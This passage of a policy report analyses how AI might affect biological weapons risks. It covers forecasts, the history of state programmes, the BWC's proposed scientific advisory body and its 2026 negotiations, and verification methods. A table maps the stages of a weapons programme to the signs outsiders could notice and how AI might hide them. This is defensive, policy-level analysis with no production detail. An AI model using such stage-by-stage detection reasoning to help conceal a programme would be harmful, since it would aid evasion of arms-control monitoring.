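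AI also lags on tasks without a clear right answer. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train a model to improve. METR has added tasks that need more judgement, including one in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Developing a biological agent involves slow experiments with ambiguous results, so it probably resembles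 this messy work more than METR's software tasks.

Forecasters who know they have been too cautious can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best score would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. After a model scored about 12 hours in February, Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed more than 100 hours. The best public score in November was 27 hours. The change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but so far the original forecast looks more accurate than the correction.

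### Half a century of fears about biological weapons

Forecasts have often underestimated the pace of AI progress, but biological weapons have so far spread less than warnings predicted. Guthrie of CBW Events notes that the weapons did not become widespread in the way many commentators had feared for half a century. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (October 2025), Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since the start of the twentieth century, with at most ten active at once, in the late 1970s. In April 2025 the US government reported that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, that Iran still intended to research agents for offensive purposes, and that some of China's activities raised concerns. Even counting all four, the total would be less than half the peak.

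Guthrie gives the BWC much of the credit. Cross and Carus think the weapons' lack of military usefulness mattered more and made states willing to sign a ban. They point out that the number of programmes has not risen even though the norms against them have arguably weakened. The number of programmes also peaked after the treaty took effect in 1975, which gives their view some support.

A forecast depends on which of these explanations is right. If states avoided the weapons because they were unpredictable and of little use, a treaty body should watch for AI that makes them easier to control. If the treaty restrained states, political support for it matters more. It is hard to separate the two explanations using the historical record, because for the past 50 years the weapons have been both banned and of doubtful use.

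The record also depends on intelligence that has often been wrong. During the Second World War, the Allies overestimated Germany's biological weapons work and seem not to have known how large Japan's was. The United States later badly underestimated the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Cross and Carus think intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small covert programmes. Their low count is good evidence that large-scale use has been rare, but weaker evidence about secret development, which the BWC also bans.

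### Does laboratory skill still hold attackers back?

One explanation for the false alarms is that commentators paid too much attention to technology and too little to the people who have to make it work. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, writing for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, accepts that AI could contribute to biological weapons but calls the possibility "distant". Vogel stresses that tacit knowledge mattered in past state and non-state programmes. AI can analyse only what people have measured or written down, so an AI-based threat assessment may also overlook a programme's lack of practical skill.

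Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose work Cross and Carus summarise, has long argued that biological weapons are difficult to develop and produce because of problems inside and outside a programme. The history Cross and Carus describe fits this. Most state programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never had effective weapons. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the means to spread agents on a large scale. A militarily useful programme needs funding, contracts, equipment, buildings and experienced people, which a better design does not provide. Cross and Carus also quote researchers at Cambridge who expect AI to help with design but see the move to repeated physical testing as "a significant pinch point".

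Others think that people exaggerate how much protection tacit knowledge gives. Cross and Carus cite Brent and McKelvey (2025) and Luckey and colleagues (2025) for this view. AI could pass on some undocumented know-how and control machines that do the manual work. Vogel mentions automated cloud laboratories as a possible future way to produce weapons remotely and on demand. Automation could also reduce the number of people a programme needs, which would weaken the arguments from both organisation and skill.

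Historical programmes alone can't settle this dispute, because none of them had modern AI. Cross and Carus's description of AI's effect on novices and moderately skilled actors as "untested and unproven" was fair when they wrote. The laboratory trial has since tested the effect on novices, and its null result favours the sceptics, at least for the models of mid-2025. The trial doesn't show how much AI helps an experienced team or one with automated equipment.

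After learning the trial's result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with language models would complete the central tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. The argument about skill has usually lacked dated predictions like these, which a repeat trial could test. If 30% of novices succeeded in 2027, for example, the sceptics would have to explain why progress had been so much faster than forecast.

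### Would states join an arms race?

Cross and Carus consider a biological arms race "highly unlikely". In past races, such as the one between Britain and Germany to build battleships, each side could see the other's weapons and compare them with its own. Biological programmes are secret and rarely keep stockpiles, relying on plants that can start production when needed. A rival would have no clear way to tell whether it had caught up. The weapons also make a poor deterrent, because a government would have to announce that it had them and so admit to breaking the treaty.

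Cross and Carus also reject what they call technological determinism, the belief that states will adopt a weapon because science has made it possible. The life sciences have advanced greatly without a matching rise in the number of known biological weapons programmes. Russia has spent a decade accusing the United States and others of running such programmes, and there is no evidence that these accusations led any country to start one.

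The Russian example is a weak test because, as Cross and Carus acknowledge, most of the world seems to have rejected the accusations. Credible evidence of a real programme might have a different effect. The history they recount also gives technology a larger role than their conclusion suggests. In the 1930s and 1940s, scientific advisers such as Frederick Banting in Canada and Paul Fildes in Britain helped to start programmes because they saw that biological agents could in theory become weapons, though they had only vague ideas of their military use. Enthusiasm for AI could similarly help to start new programmes, even if the resulting weapons were not very useful.

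The BWC also covers more than arms races, since one state with a secret programme would violate Article I even if no other state copied it. Cross and Carus think assassination, sabotage and attacks on crops or livestock are more likely than a massive release of a lethal pathogen. Their argument is a good reason to doubt predictions that many states will build large arsenals, but it gives little reassurance about small covert programmes. They also describe the prospects as they stand "currently" and give no end date, so a delegate can't treat their conclusion as a ten-year forecast.

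### Why forecasts of attacks are so hard to score

Analysts can check forecasts of AI capability within a few years, but they can hardly check forecasts of actual attacks at all. Forecasts of how well AI would do on written tests have tended to predict slower progress than occurred.

A common scoring method subtracts the forecast probability from 1 if the event happens and from 0 if it doesn't, then squares the result, so lower scores are better. For the Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% would score about 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% about 0.84, a gap of roughly 0.12. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a major attack next year at 1% and another at 0.005%. If no attack happens, the first scores 0.0001 and the second almost exactly zero. This gap is more than 1,000 times smaller than the Olympiad gap, and it favours the lower forecast in every year without an attack, whichever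 forecaster is right about the risk.

Outcomes alone don't show whether a forecaster judged the danger correctly. Someone who always predicted "no attack" would have a perfect score until the first attack. The old warnings about biological weapons were wrong about what would happen, but they may have been right that the danger was real, and may even have helped reduce it by building support for the BWC.

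So far there is only poor evidence that people who forecast well on questions with known answers can be trusted on questions without them. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Parry and colleagues looked separately at the 15 forecasters who had best predicted the laboratory trial. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, not far from the whole group's 0.3%. A quarter of them said 0.01% or less and another quarter said 0.725% or more, so estimates in the top and bottom quarters differed by a factor of more than 70.

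## How do treaty bodies review science?

Judgements about AI go out of date quickly, but under the BWC nobody is responsible for updating them. Article XII requires members to take new scientific and technological developments into account when they review the treaty, but it creates no body to study them. Members have so far relied on papers for Review Conferences and on yearly expert meetings. They are now negotiating a permanent scientific body, whose design will affect how often they hear about new threats, who tells them, and whether they can act before the next Review Conference.

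### Papers and yearly meetings

Before a Review Conference, governments and the treaty's support unit submit papers on what has changed in the life sciences. Each paper gives the view of whoever wrote it. No expert body weighs the papers against one another and issues a joint finding.

Members also discuss science between conferences. From 2012 to 2015 it was a standing agenda item at their expert meeting and their annual Meeting of States Parties, according to the report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2013). Members later scheduled a separate two-day expert meeting on science for each year from 2018 to 2020. Any member could take part, and a different group of countries would provide the chair each year, according to the report of the BWC Meeting of Experts (2019). The outcome was a factual report of the discussion.

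That allowed six days on science in three years, with a new chair each time. Delegates could hear good presentations on a new technology, but no standing group of experts reassessed it a year later. Two governments could also cite different speakers from the same meeting.

### The 2022 decision and the Trieste trial

In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference decided "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism that would assess relevant science and advise members. Before the mechanism could exist, the Working Group would have to recommend a design and a later conference would have to adopt it.

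The conference used almost the same words for a second mechanism, which would help members cooperate in peaceful biology under Article X. Negotiators have kept the two together since. In August 2026 they reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other, which CBW Events takes as a sign of how closely delegations link them politically. A country that wants more help with its laboratories may therefore withhold support for the science body until it gets a good offer on cooperation.

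The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, simulated a scientific advisory body for the BWC in Trieste in February 2024. Experts from all five of the UN's regional groups took part, with AI as their subject. They made no recommendations and had no mandate from governments to make any. The simulation helped show how experts from different regions might discuss AI together, but it could not show whether governments would accept findings they disliked.

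The Ninth Review Conference urged the Working Group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. Delegates had agreed on only about half of the draft report when the group's December 2025 session closed, according to CBW Events (2025).

### The three parts of the proposed body

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (1 October 2025) contains a complete design for the science body. Delegates have since changed parts of it, but the three-part structure in the table remained as of August 2026.

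| Part | Members | Formal meetings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each member state that nominates one | Four days a year | A broad review of the year's topics |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts | Two meetings a year, three days each | A report with findings and recommendations |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts each, including outsiders | As needed | A report on one specific issue, by a set date |

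The Review Group would meet first each year and send its review to the Reporting Committee, which would study the same topics in more depth. The Review Conference would appoint the committee's members from government nominees, but the members would serve as independent experts and not speak for their countries. If a subject needed closer study, the committee could recommend a temporary working group.

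The Review Group is open to all members because a threat list from 25 people, however well chosen, could meet the same objection as the geographically narrow panels described earlier. But a group that large cannot go into much detail. The Working Group's sessions run six hours a day, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. If the Review Group kept the same hours and all 189 members sent an expert, each expert would have less than eight minutes to speak during the four-day meeting, so the committee would have to do most of the assessment.

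Attendance could also be uneven. Under the October 2025 draft, member countries' compulsory contributions would cover the committee members' costs of taking part, but the draft makes no similar provision for the Review Group. At the Working Group's August 2026 session, 33 experts from developing countries attended through a sponsorship programme that depends on donations from a few governments and the European Union. Without similar funding, the Review Group could be open to every country but hear mainly from those that can afford the trip.

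The draft would add three full-time staff to the support unit, nearly doubling its current staff of four. It would also give the standing bodies a combined ten days of formal meetings a year, compared with two for the earlier expert meetings.

Committee members may come from research institutions, universities, biological companies, and defence and military organisations. The list does not include AI companies, whose staff know the most about unreleased models, though those staff could join a temporary working group as outside experts or attend one by invitation. All members of the three bodies must be citizens of countries in the treaty, so an Israeli AI researcher, for example, could serve only if they were also a citizen of a treaty country.

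Setting up a temporary working group would also take time. The draft requires a written silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a government objects before a deadline. One objection could block a group on AI, and even without one, the group could not start until it had enough money.

### Who chooses the topics

In the October 2025 draft, the Review Conference sets broad themes by consensus, and the annual Meeting of States Parties can assign specific topics within them. The science body and individual governments can also propose topics. Several delegations dislike giving the annual meeting more power, and the wording they considered in August 2026 no longer mentioned the annual meeting in this passage. Under that wording, the Review Group would discuss topics from the Review Conference and any others that members approve. Delegates agreed on a version of that paragraph on 21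 August, according to a United Nations transcript.

How broadly the conference defines its themes will matter a great deal. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the Ninth Review Conference, so a detailed list of topics from that meeting could easily have left out language models. A theme such as "AI and the life sciences" would let experts move from design tools to AI agents as the technology changed. If the theme were "protein design", they would need members' approval to look at agents, and it isn't yet clear whether every member would have to agree.

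Delegates removed one restriction in August 2026. The text had allowed the science body to monitor developments and report on them to members "upon their request". On 19 August South Korea proposed deleting those three words, and Russia agreed on condition that the body's reporting stayed "consistent with its terms of reference", according to a United Nations transcript. The body would still have to follow the rules on topics, but it could tell members about a development within those topics without being asked.

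The change fits the advice in the International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), which recommends that members be flexible about what they ask the body to study and that its experts also give advice on their own initiative. It also calls for good communication between the experts and the people they advise, and for the body to be visible at the treaty's meetings.

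The draft is weaker on communication. The experts would meet in closed session, which may help them speak freely, and the main product would be a written report. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes an August 2026 discussion where people from several advisory bodies compared their experience. The lesson from the UN Secretary-General's scientific board was that advice has an impact only once someone translates it for diplomats, for example in short briefs and informal briefings. The experts in the Review Group could help by explaining the committee's findings to their own governments, although the draft does not require them to.

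### Consensus and dissent

Under the October 2025 draft, both standing bodies and any temporary working group would adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". This most likely means that everyone must agree that the report describes the discussion fairly, including the disagreements, even if they don't agree with each other's views. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) records that governments debated in August 2025 what "consensus" should mean in the science body's reports.

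The difference matters when experts are as divided as they are on AI. Suppose 20 committee members think a new genome model will make no difference to biological weapons within five years, and five think it could make a large difference. If consensus means agreeing on the conclusion, the five could block the report, or all 25 could settle on a sentence so vague that nobody objects. If it means agreeing on a fair record, the report would give both views and the reasons for them. Speakers at the UNIDIR event favoured the second approach and said an open record of dissent is often more useful.

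Members need more than a record of minority views, but the draft doesn't call for the number of experts on each side or for any probabilities. The text would allow the committee to publish an anonymous table of its members' estimates, as Kemp and colleagues did with their scores, and this would take little effort.

### A body with no stated horizon

The draft sets no time horizon. Its terms of reference call for advice on developments that "could pose a significant risk for purposes contrary to the Convention", without specifying whether that means next year or in 20 years. Another part encourages governments to use horizon scanning for early warning of technologies that someone could misuse, but this is voluntary and also has no set period. A temporary working group would have a deadline for finishing its report, but that deadline would not define how far ahead the group should look.

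Nobody could therefore check the committee's findings later, and its members could appear to disagree about the science when they only had different periods in mind, as can happen with the time bands in horizon scans.

The committee could fix this without changing its terms of reference by attaching a time period to each finding. Writing the rule into the terms would be safer, though, because the membership will change and new experts could adopt a different practice.

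Careless wording about time can survive for years in treaty documents. In 2011 the Seventh Review Conference asked members to report "at least biannually" on how they carry out Article X, and the Eighth repeated the request in 2016. "Biannually" can mean twice a year or once every two years in English. Delegates in August 2026 had to compare all six official language versions, and found that the other five clearly meant every other year. People who had attended the conferences remembered what they had intended, but what a committee meant by "near-term" would be harder to recover after most of its members had left.

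### Annual reports or five-yearly ones

The sharpest argument about the science body in August 2026 was over when members should receive its reports. In the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript from 18 August, most speakers on this point asked for advice every year. Russia wanted the reports to go to the Review Conference, which meets every five years.

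Russia argued on legal grounds that the Review Conference is the right place to consider scientific developments, because Article XII mentions them in connection with the review of the treaty. It also saw no need for a separate consolidated report, since the annual reports would reach the conference anyway. Cuba agreed that a second report would be duplication and opposed sending reports to the annual Meeting of States Parties. Iran proposed that the committee submit a consolidated report to the Review Group in the year before a conference, and that the Review Group then send its own advice to the conference.

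The United Kingdom replied that holding back the yearly findings until the next conference "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice". Panama said that five years was too long to wait, and pointed out that members would not wait five years to approve cooperation projects. Singapore said it could support any wording that provided timely reports, preferably every year. The United States proposed an annual report to the Meeting of States Parties, and France, Germany and South Korea supported the idea. Niger suggested both an annual report and a consolidated one before each conference.

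Germany also noticed a practical problem with Iran's plan. The Review Group would normally meet before the committee, so it might have no chance to consider the committee's report before the conference opened.

Part of the confusion came from the drafting. The Chair asked whether delegates could "remove the brackets" around the words "for consideration by the review conference", and nobody objected. South Korea, France and Panama then said they had misunderstood what they were agreeing to. South Korea had thought the bracketed words would be deleted, but removing the brackets made them part of the agreed text. The Chair complained that delegates had "lost half an hour for nothing" after they argued about whether to reopen the text.

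Pakistan led a small group that found a compromise the next day. The committee will write a report every year and send it to members. In the year of a Review Conference, the support unit will combine all the annual reports since the previous conference into one document and send it to the conference. Pakistan explained that members should know the reports were not "piling in the cold storage". The full meeting accepted both paragraphs.

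The compromise would greatly affect how soon members hear about a threat. Suppose the Tenth Review Conference sets up the body in 2027, and a year later the committee finds that AI has made a dangerous step much easier. Members would receive that finding in 2028 with annual reports, but not until 2032 if reports went only to Review Conferences.

The five-year document will be less useful because it will contain the old reports without any requirement that someone review them. A finding from 2028 that had become badly outdated by 2030 would still appear in the 2032 compilation, next to later reports that might contradict it. Under an earlier draft of the text, the committee would have written a consolidated report that "reviews and assesses" developments, which would have given the experts a chance to correct their earlier findings. They could still do so by beginning each annual report with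 a list of findings that no longer hold.

Members may also receive a report every year without being able to act on it every year. Delegates had set aside the question of what the annual Meeting of States Parties may decide because they disagreed too strongly. If the meeting gains no new powers, members could learn of a new danger in 2028 and have to wait until 2032 for a collective decision, unless they called a special conference. Individual governments could respond sooner through their own laws, and national action matters most for many AI-related measures, such as rules for DNA suppliers.

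### The chemical weapons board as a model

The negotiators have an existing model in the Chemical Weapons Convention's Scientific Advisory Board, which is part of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its 25 members serve in a personal capacity and for limited terms. UNIDIR credits these rules, along with an informal balance of regions and of men and women, with keeping the board independent and legitimate. The board uses temporary working groups for particular subjects, including one on AI, and reports on scientific developments before that treaty's five-yearly reviews.

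The BWC draft takes several features from the chemical board: the number of experts, their service in a personal capacity and the use of temporary groups. In August 2025 the Chair also proposed reporting powers for the science body based on those of the chemical board. The chemical board differs in two main ways. It has no equivalent of the open-ended Review Group, and it advises the head of a permanent organisation, who can pass the advice to governments and assign staff to work on it. The BWC committee would report directly to the treaty's members, with only the small support unit to assist it. Useful advice could therefore go unused unless a government chose to take it up.

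Delegates disagreed about how far to copy the chemical board's rules on conflicts of interest. Under the text they discussed on 18 August 2026, each expert would be asked to submit a statement about any activity that could affect their impartiality, or appear to. Russia saw no need for this, arguing that governments are responsible for choosing suitable people and that opponents could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. Cuba objected that nobody could check the statements. The Chair also had doubts, and asked several times what would happen to an expert who didn't disclose shares in a large biological company.

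Canada answered that scientists routinely declare conflicts of interest and that the purpose is openness, not punishment. The United States added that an expert with no conflicts might give less valuable advice. France wanted the declarations made before experts were appointed, so that governments could reconsider their choice, and Peru wanted them to continue throughout an expert's term, because conflicts can arise later. The United Kingdom suggested that the chair of the body could review the membership of anyone who made a false or incomplete declaration. India proposed making the declarations voluntary, which Panama thought could undermine the whole body.

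Both sides used the chemical board as evidence. India said that experience under the Chemical Weapons Convention may have raised concerns about governments politicising conflicts of interest. Poland's delegate, citing previous experience, said they had never seen a government misuse the board's rules to question a member's impartiality. In answer to the Chair's question, Panama pointed out that at the OPCW a member with a conflict can already be asked to give up the activity that causes it or to stay out of the work it affects. Poland's account is somewhat better evidence than India's because it is more specific, although other people may have seen cases that Poland's delegate did not.

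The outcome will matter more for AI than for most subjects on the body's list. People who understand the most advanced models often work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or receive research money from them. Their advice would be hard to replace, but members would need to know about those ties before relying on an expert's judgement that a company's model is safe.

Delegations also disagreed about geographical representation. Niger wanted the text to require that the experts reflect "equitable geographical representation", rather than ask governments to give it due regard. South Africa, Panama, Algeria, Thailand, Iran and China supported some version of this, and most of them also accepted a reference to gender balance. The United States wanted no reference to either and was the only delegation that did not join the consensus that day.

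### The last session and the two conferences after it

In the Working Group's draft, green text has been formally agreed, yellow text has been agreed only in informal talks, and uncoloured text is still open. On 18 August 2026 the Chair reported that 90.6 per cent of the text was green. By the end of the month, the support unit calculated that green and yellow text together made up 93.5 per cent. Comparing the two figures doesn't show how much progress delegates made in between, because the second includes yellow text.

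Neither figure measures how close members are to a deal. All the green text is provisional, and if members don't agree on the whole report, no government has to stand by the parts it accepted. The remaining few per cent includes some of the hardest questions. In August the Chair set aside the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting, and later did the same with sanctions and other "unilateral coercive measures". Members have disagreed over sanctions and export controls for decades.

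CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft's direction. The August transcripts show that the divisions varied more on individual points, with the United States sometimes alone and sometimes siding with Russia. Because the group needs consensus, an objection from any of these three can stop a paragraph.

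Delegations also withhold agreement on one part of the report to win agreement on another. On 18 August Russia refused to confirm several sentences about the science body, including one on a reserve list of up to ten replacement experts, until other delegations confirmed a paragraph in the section on verification. Russia stated no objection to the reserve list itself. Delegates agreed a paragraph on replacing committee members three days later, so the tactic caused only a delay. The same tactic could let a dispute about inspections or legal obligations block a scientific body that almost everyone wants.

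To speed up the talks, the Chair divided the open questions among several small groups that met at the same time. Smaller countries had trouble keeping up because some delegations had only one person available. Pakistan acknowledged that many delegates had missed the talks on the science body because they were following other groups. A government that could not follow the negotiations may be less willing to accept the result or to trust the resulting body.

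The Working Group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with members yet to reach agreement, and is due to end on 11 December. Guterres urged them to agree on the report that week so that the Tenth Review Conference could adopt its recommendations and carry them out "without delay", Hürriyet Daily News reported. He also asked governments to give the new mechanisms enough people and money. The members' annual meeting on 14–16 December will set the dates of the 2027 conference.

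If the Tenth Review Conference sets up the science body, its first annual report could reach members in 2028, with several more to follow before the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032. That conference would review the body's work and decide whether to renew its mandate. In August delegates agreed on this arrangement except for the words "by consensus", which they left open. If renewal requires consensus, any one government could end the body in 2032 by objecting. The body's experts may therefore hesitate to publish findings that embarrass a powerful member, even though they formally serve as individuals.

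Failure in December would make all of this much less likely. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the Ninth Review Conference, told delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He was still optimistic about December, but warned that members would not repeat the work of the past four years. Guthrie of CBW Events thinks many governments would be unwilling, after a failure, to spend another four years on a process that might produce nothing. Members would then have only their existing papers and occasional meetings in 2027, while AI capabilities are changing much faster than in 2022.

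Guthrie has heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum would work better, and suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as the obvious choice. Scientific advice that helped people investigate alleged attacks would fall within its scope. The Protocol also has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators would not need to balance a science body against a cooperation mechanism. But the Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons. A science body under it would have a clear reason to study how to recognise an AI-designed agent after an attack, but much less reason to warn governments about secret development years before an attack.

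## What could verification check?

A scientific body could warn members that AI had made some step towards a biological weapon easier, but it could not tell them whether a government had taken that step, which is what verification is meant to find out. *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025), a paper for the International Science Council, distinguishes verification, a process, from compliance, the requirement states must meet. BWC members would have to settle both, because inspectors can't judge a state until governments agree what it should be doing and what would count as evidence that it isn't.

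### Why biology is hard to verify

The same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon. Fluegel (2025) writes in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that an observer therefore can't immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme, and that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible. Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) argue in an NTI study, *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, that peaceful and hostile uses overlap more in biology than in the technologies covered by other arms control treaties, and that more of the economy depends on biology.

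Measuring quantities is little help in verifying biological arms control. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium and investigate any that is missing, but bacteria and viruses multiply, so even a very small stock can matter. Hospitals and vaccine laboratories also have good reasons to keep small stocks.

Inspectors also cannot concentrate only on the most dangerous places. Zakaria and Naik point out that a weapon could come from a laboratory below the highest safety level, or from a network of small laboratories with AI design tools and their own machines for making DNA. They also think lists of dangerous germs can give governments a false sense of security, because someone could alter an organism that seems harmless.

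Evidence collected from a distance can mislead. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that nobody had inspected, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) presents this as a biological case, although US officials at the time alleged that the factory was involved in making a nerve agent.

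### What members tried between 1991 and 2001

Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War drew attention to its biological weapons programme and to the BWC's lack of any way to verify compliance. That year the Third Review Conference set up a group of government experts, usually called VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993, according to The Trench, a blog on disarmament. It assessed 21 measures, from monitoring scientific publications to inspecting sites.

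VEREX concluded that combinations of these measures would strengthen the treaty, but acknowledged that some depended on equipment with limited commercial availability. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes the negotiations that followed. In 1994 members created an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and it held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. The talks covered definitions, CBMs and peaceful cooperation under Article X as well as verification, although people often call the result a verification protocol. The negotiators' last draft had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

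In 2001 the group's chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text. Several states criticised it or wanted to return to the old draft. The United States rejected it mid-year, saying the system would be ineffective. The US government also worried about exposing its biodefence work, and US drug and biotechnology companies feared the protocol would lead to the theft of trade secrets. Other major powers shared some of these concerns, and the talks collapsed.

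The chemical industry had raised the same objection to the chemical weapons treaty a few years earlier, but accepted the treaty anyway. Revill and colleagues quote Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector, who thought chemical companies did so partly out of "historical guilt" about their role in chemical weapons. Biological companies had no such history and never accepted proposals for intrusive inspections.

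VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in treaty verification, argues in *Verification and monitoring of human, animal and plant pathogens and toxins* that UN inspections in Iraq proved the techniques for biological verification. It has a point about the techniques, but the conditions were unusual. Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council had imposed the inspections, whereas a BWC system would need the consent of the states it inspected.

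### Mapping the route to a weapon

VEREX began with a list of measures. VERTIC and King's College London have instead begun with the weapon and worked back to the measures. They borrowed a method called acquisition path analysis from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. As UNIDIR describes their work, they took hypothetical biological cases, mapped the stages from acquiring an agent to having a weapon, and identified the "observables" along the way, meaning signs that someone outside the programme could notice. They then assessed which monitoring measures would pick up each sign. A simplified map for a state programme might look like this:

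| Stage | What outsiders might notice | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and recruitment | Budgets, contracts, specialists who change jobs or stop publishing | A smaller team would leave fewer signs |
| Acquiring or designing an agent | Purchases, transfers of material, DNA orders | Work on a computer is hard to see, but the programme still needs physical material |
| Testing | Test sites, safety equipment, waste | Better predictions could reduce the number of physical tests |
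| Production | Buildings, equipment, supplies, waste, traces in samples | Automation could reduce staff, but the materials and the product remain |
| Preparing for delivery | Specialised equipment, military training | Probably little |
| Release | Unusual outbreaks, samples from patients or the environment | Probably little, and AI may help investigators |

Governments can use the map to compare measures by the confidence they provide, their intrusiveness and their cost. Reading published papers, for example, is cheap and unintrusive, but a secret programme is unlikely to publish its results. Taking samples inside a plant could provide much stronger evidence, but it costs more and might expose trade secrets. A government that objects to sampling can use the map to look for another measure that covers the same stage.

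VERTIC and King's compared their approach with the existing CBMs and found important practical gaps. Such gaps could arise because a government chooses which laboratories to declare in its yearly return and will leave out any it wants to hide.

Every route to a nuclear weapon requires a few scarce materials that inspectors can measure, and the IAEA has legal agreements that let its inspectors in. Biological weapons don't depend on comparable materials, and the BWC has no inspectors. Acquisition path analysis can show BWC members where a verification measure would be useful, but they would still have to agree to let someone carry it out.

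### Which signs would AI hide?

Stiefel and colleagues divide what outsiders need to know about a programme into capacity, capability and intent. Capacity, which means buildings, equipment, staff and money, is the easiest to observe but also easy to misread. For example, the laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the centre of the US biological weapons programme, have expanded greatly since then and now do peaceful research.

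AI most directly affects capability, meaning knowledge and skill. Stiefel and colleagues cite reports that al-Qaeda had some capacity for a biological weapons programme but no capability, so it had to seek out people with the right knowledge. Intelligence agencies can observe such a search. A group that could get the same knowledge from an AI model might approach fewer experts, giving agencies fewer chances to notice it.

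If outsiders have an independent 30% chance of noticing a programme at each of four stages, they have a 76% chance (1 − 0.7^4) of noticing it at least once. That falls to 51% if AI hides two of the stages completely, or to 65% if AI only halves the chance of detection at those two. Better monitoring of the other stages can compensate. Even with two stages completely hidden, raising the chance of detection at each of the other two from 30% to 50% brings the overall chance back up to 75%.

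In practice, the chances of detection at each stage would not be independent, because a government that hides one stage well will probably hide the others well too. But the example helps explain why members don't need a new way to monitor AI for every advance in AI. They can also improve their chances of detecting a programme at the stages where it still has to handle physical things.

Those stages are likely to stay visible for longer. According to Stiefel and colleagues, hostile actors can now potentially design a new deadly agent on a home computer. This claim goes further than the National Academies' findings, at least for viruses, and even a successful design would still have to be made into a physical agent. The laboratory trial with novices also suggests that physical work was still a serious obstacle in 2025. Automation could weaken some of the signs of that work, but it would create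 others, such as orders for robots or the records of a company that rents out automated laboratories.

### Grading states instead of passing or failing them

Many states with no interest in weapons would do badly in a strict compliance test because they lack money and staff. Zakaria and Naik therefore want to replace a yes-or-no verdict with a scale. A BWC body would compare each state's measures with requirements that members had agreed on, such as rules for laboratories, oversight of risky research and screening of DNA orders.

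| Grade | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | The state meets every requirement |
| Substantial compliance | It reports, but some of its measures are inadequate |
| Satisfactory compliance | Its measures are inadequate in every category, but they improve each year |
| Unsatisfactory compliance | Its measures are inadequate in every category and do not improve |
| Incomplete compliance | It does not report |

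A state with a low grade would first be offered help. If it remained "unsatisfactory" for more than five years despite this help, it could face a closer review and visits. States could also contest their grades. In case members find even these grades too political, Zakaria and Naik suggest a similar scale for "resilience", rating how ready a state is to detect and deter violations without judging whether it complies.

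The scale would reward useful work, and its link to assistance might appeal to members who care most about Article X. But it would mainly measure how well a state guards against misuse by others. A government with strict laboratory rules and a well-hidden weapons programme could earn the top grade. Zakaria and Naik acknowledge that the scale can't establish non-compliance, which they say requires an investigation of an outbreak. But a secret programme that never released anything would violate Article I without causing an outbreak to investigate.

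To limit the burden on states, Zakaria and Naik would also place possible measures on a matrix by deterrent power and cost. Their examples include licensing companies that make DNA, checking their customers' identities, monitoring wastewater for disease and inspecting sites. Members could use the matrix to agree on a minimum set of measures. However, the matrix doesn't rate intrusiveness separately. Flying drones over another country's laboratories, for example, might cost little, but few governments would accept it. The ratings would also need dates, since checks on DNA customers will deter less if more laboratories make their own DNA.

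Zakaria and Naik think that many of the 21 VEREX measures, such as interviewing, monitoring and examining staff, overlap and that together they could be too intrusive. The two would start with evidence from outside a site, such as satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and the reports that states already send to the World Health Organization and the UN Security Council, and send people in only if it raised enough concern. On site, inspectors could use hand-held DNA sequencers, which give results during a visit.

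Some of the other suggestions are less convincing. Zakaria and Naik propose protecting laboratory data with blockchains, which are shared digital records that are very hard to alter secretly. SIPRI (2026) considers the same kind of technology for tracing materials and authenticating export documents. Such a record can show whether anyone changed an entry later, but not whether the original entry was true.

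### Between yearly forms and full inspections

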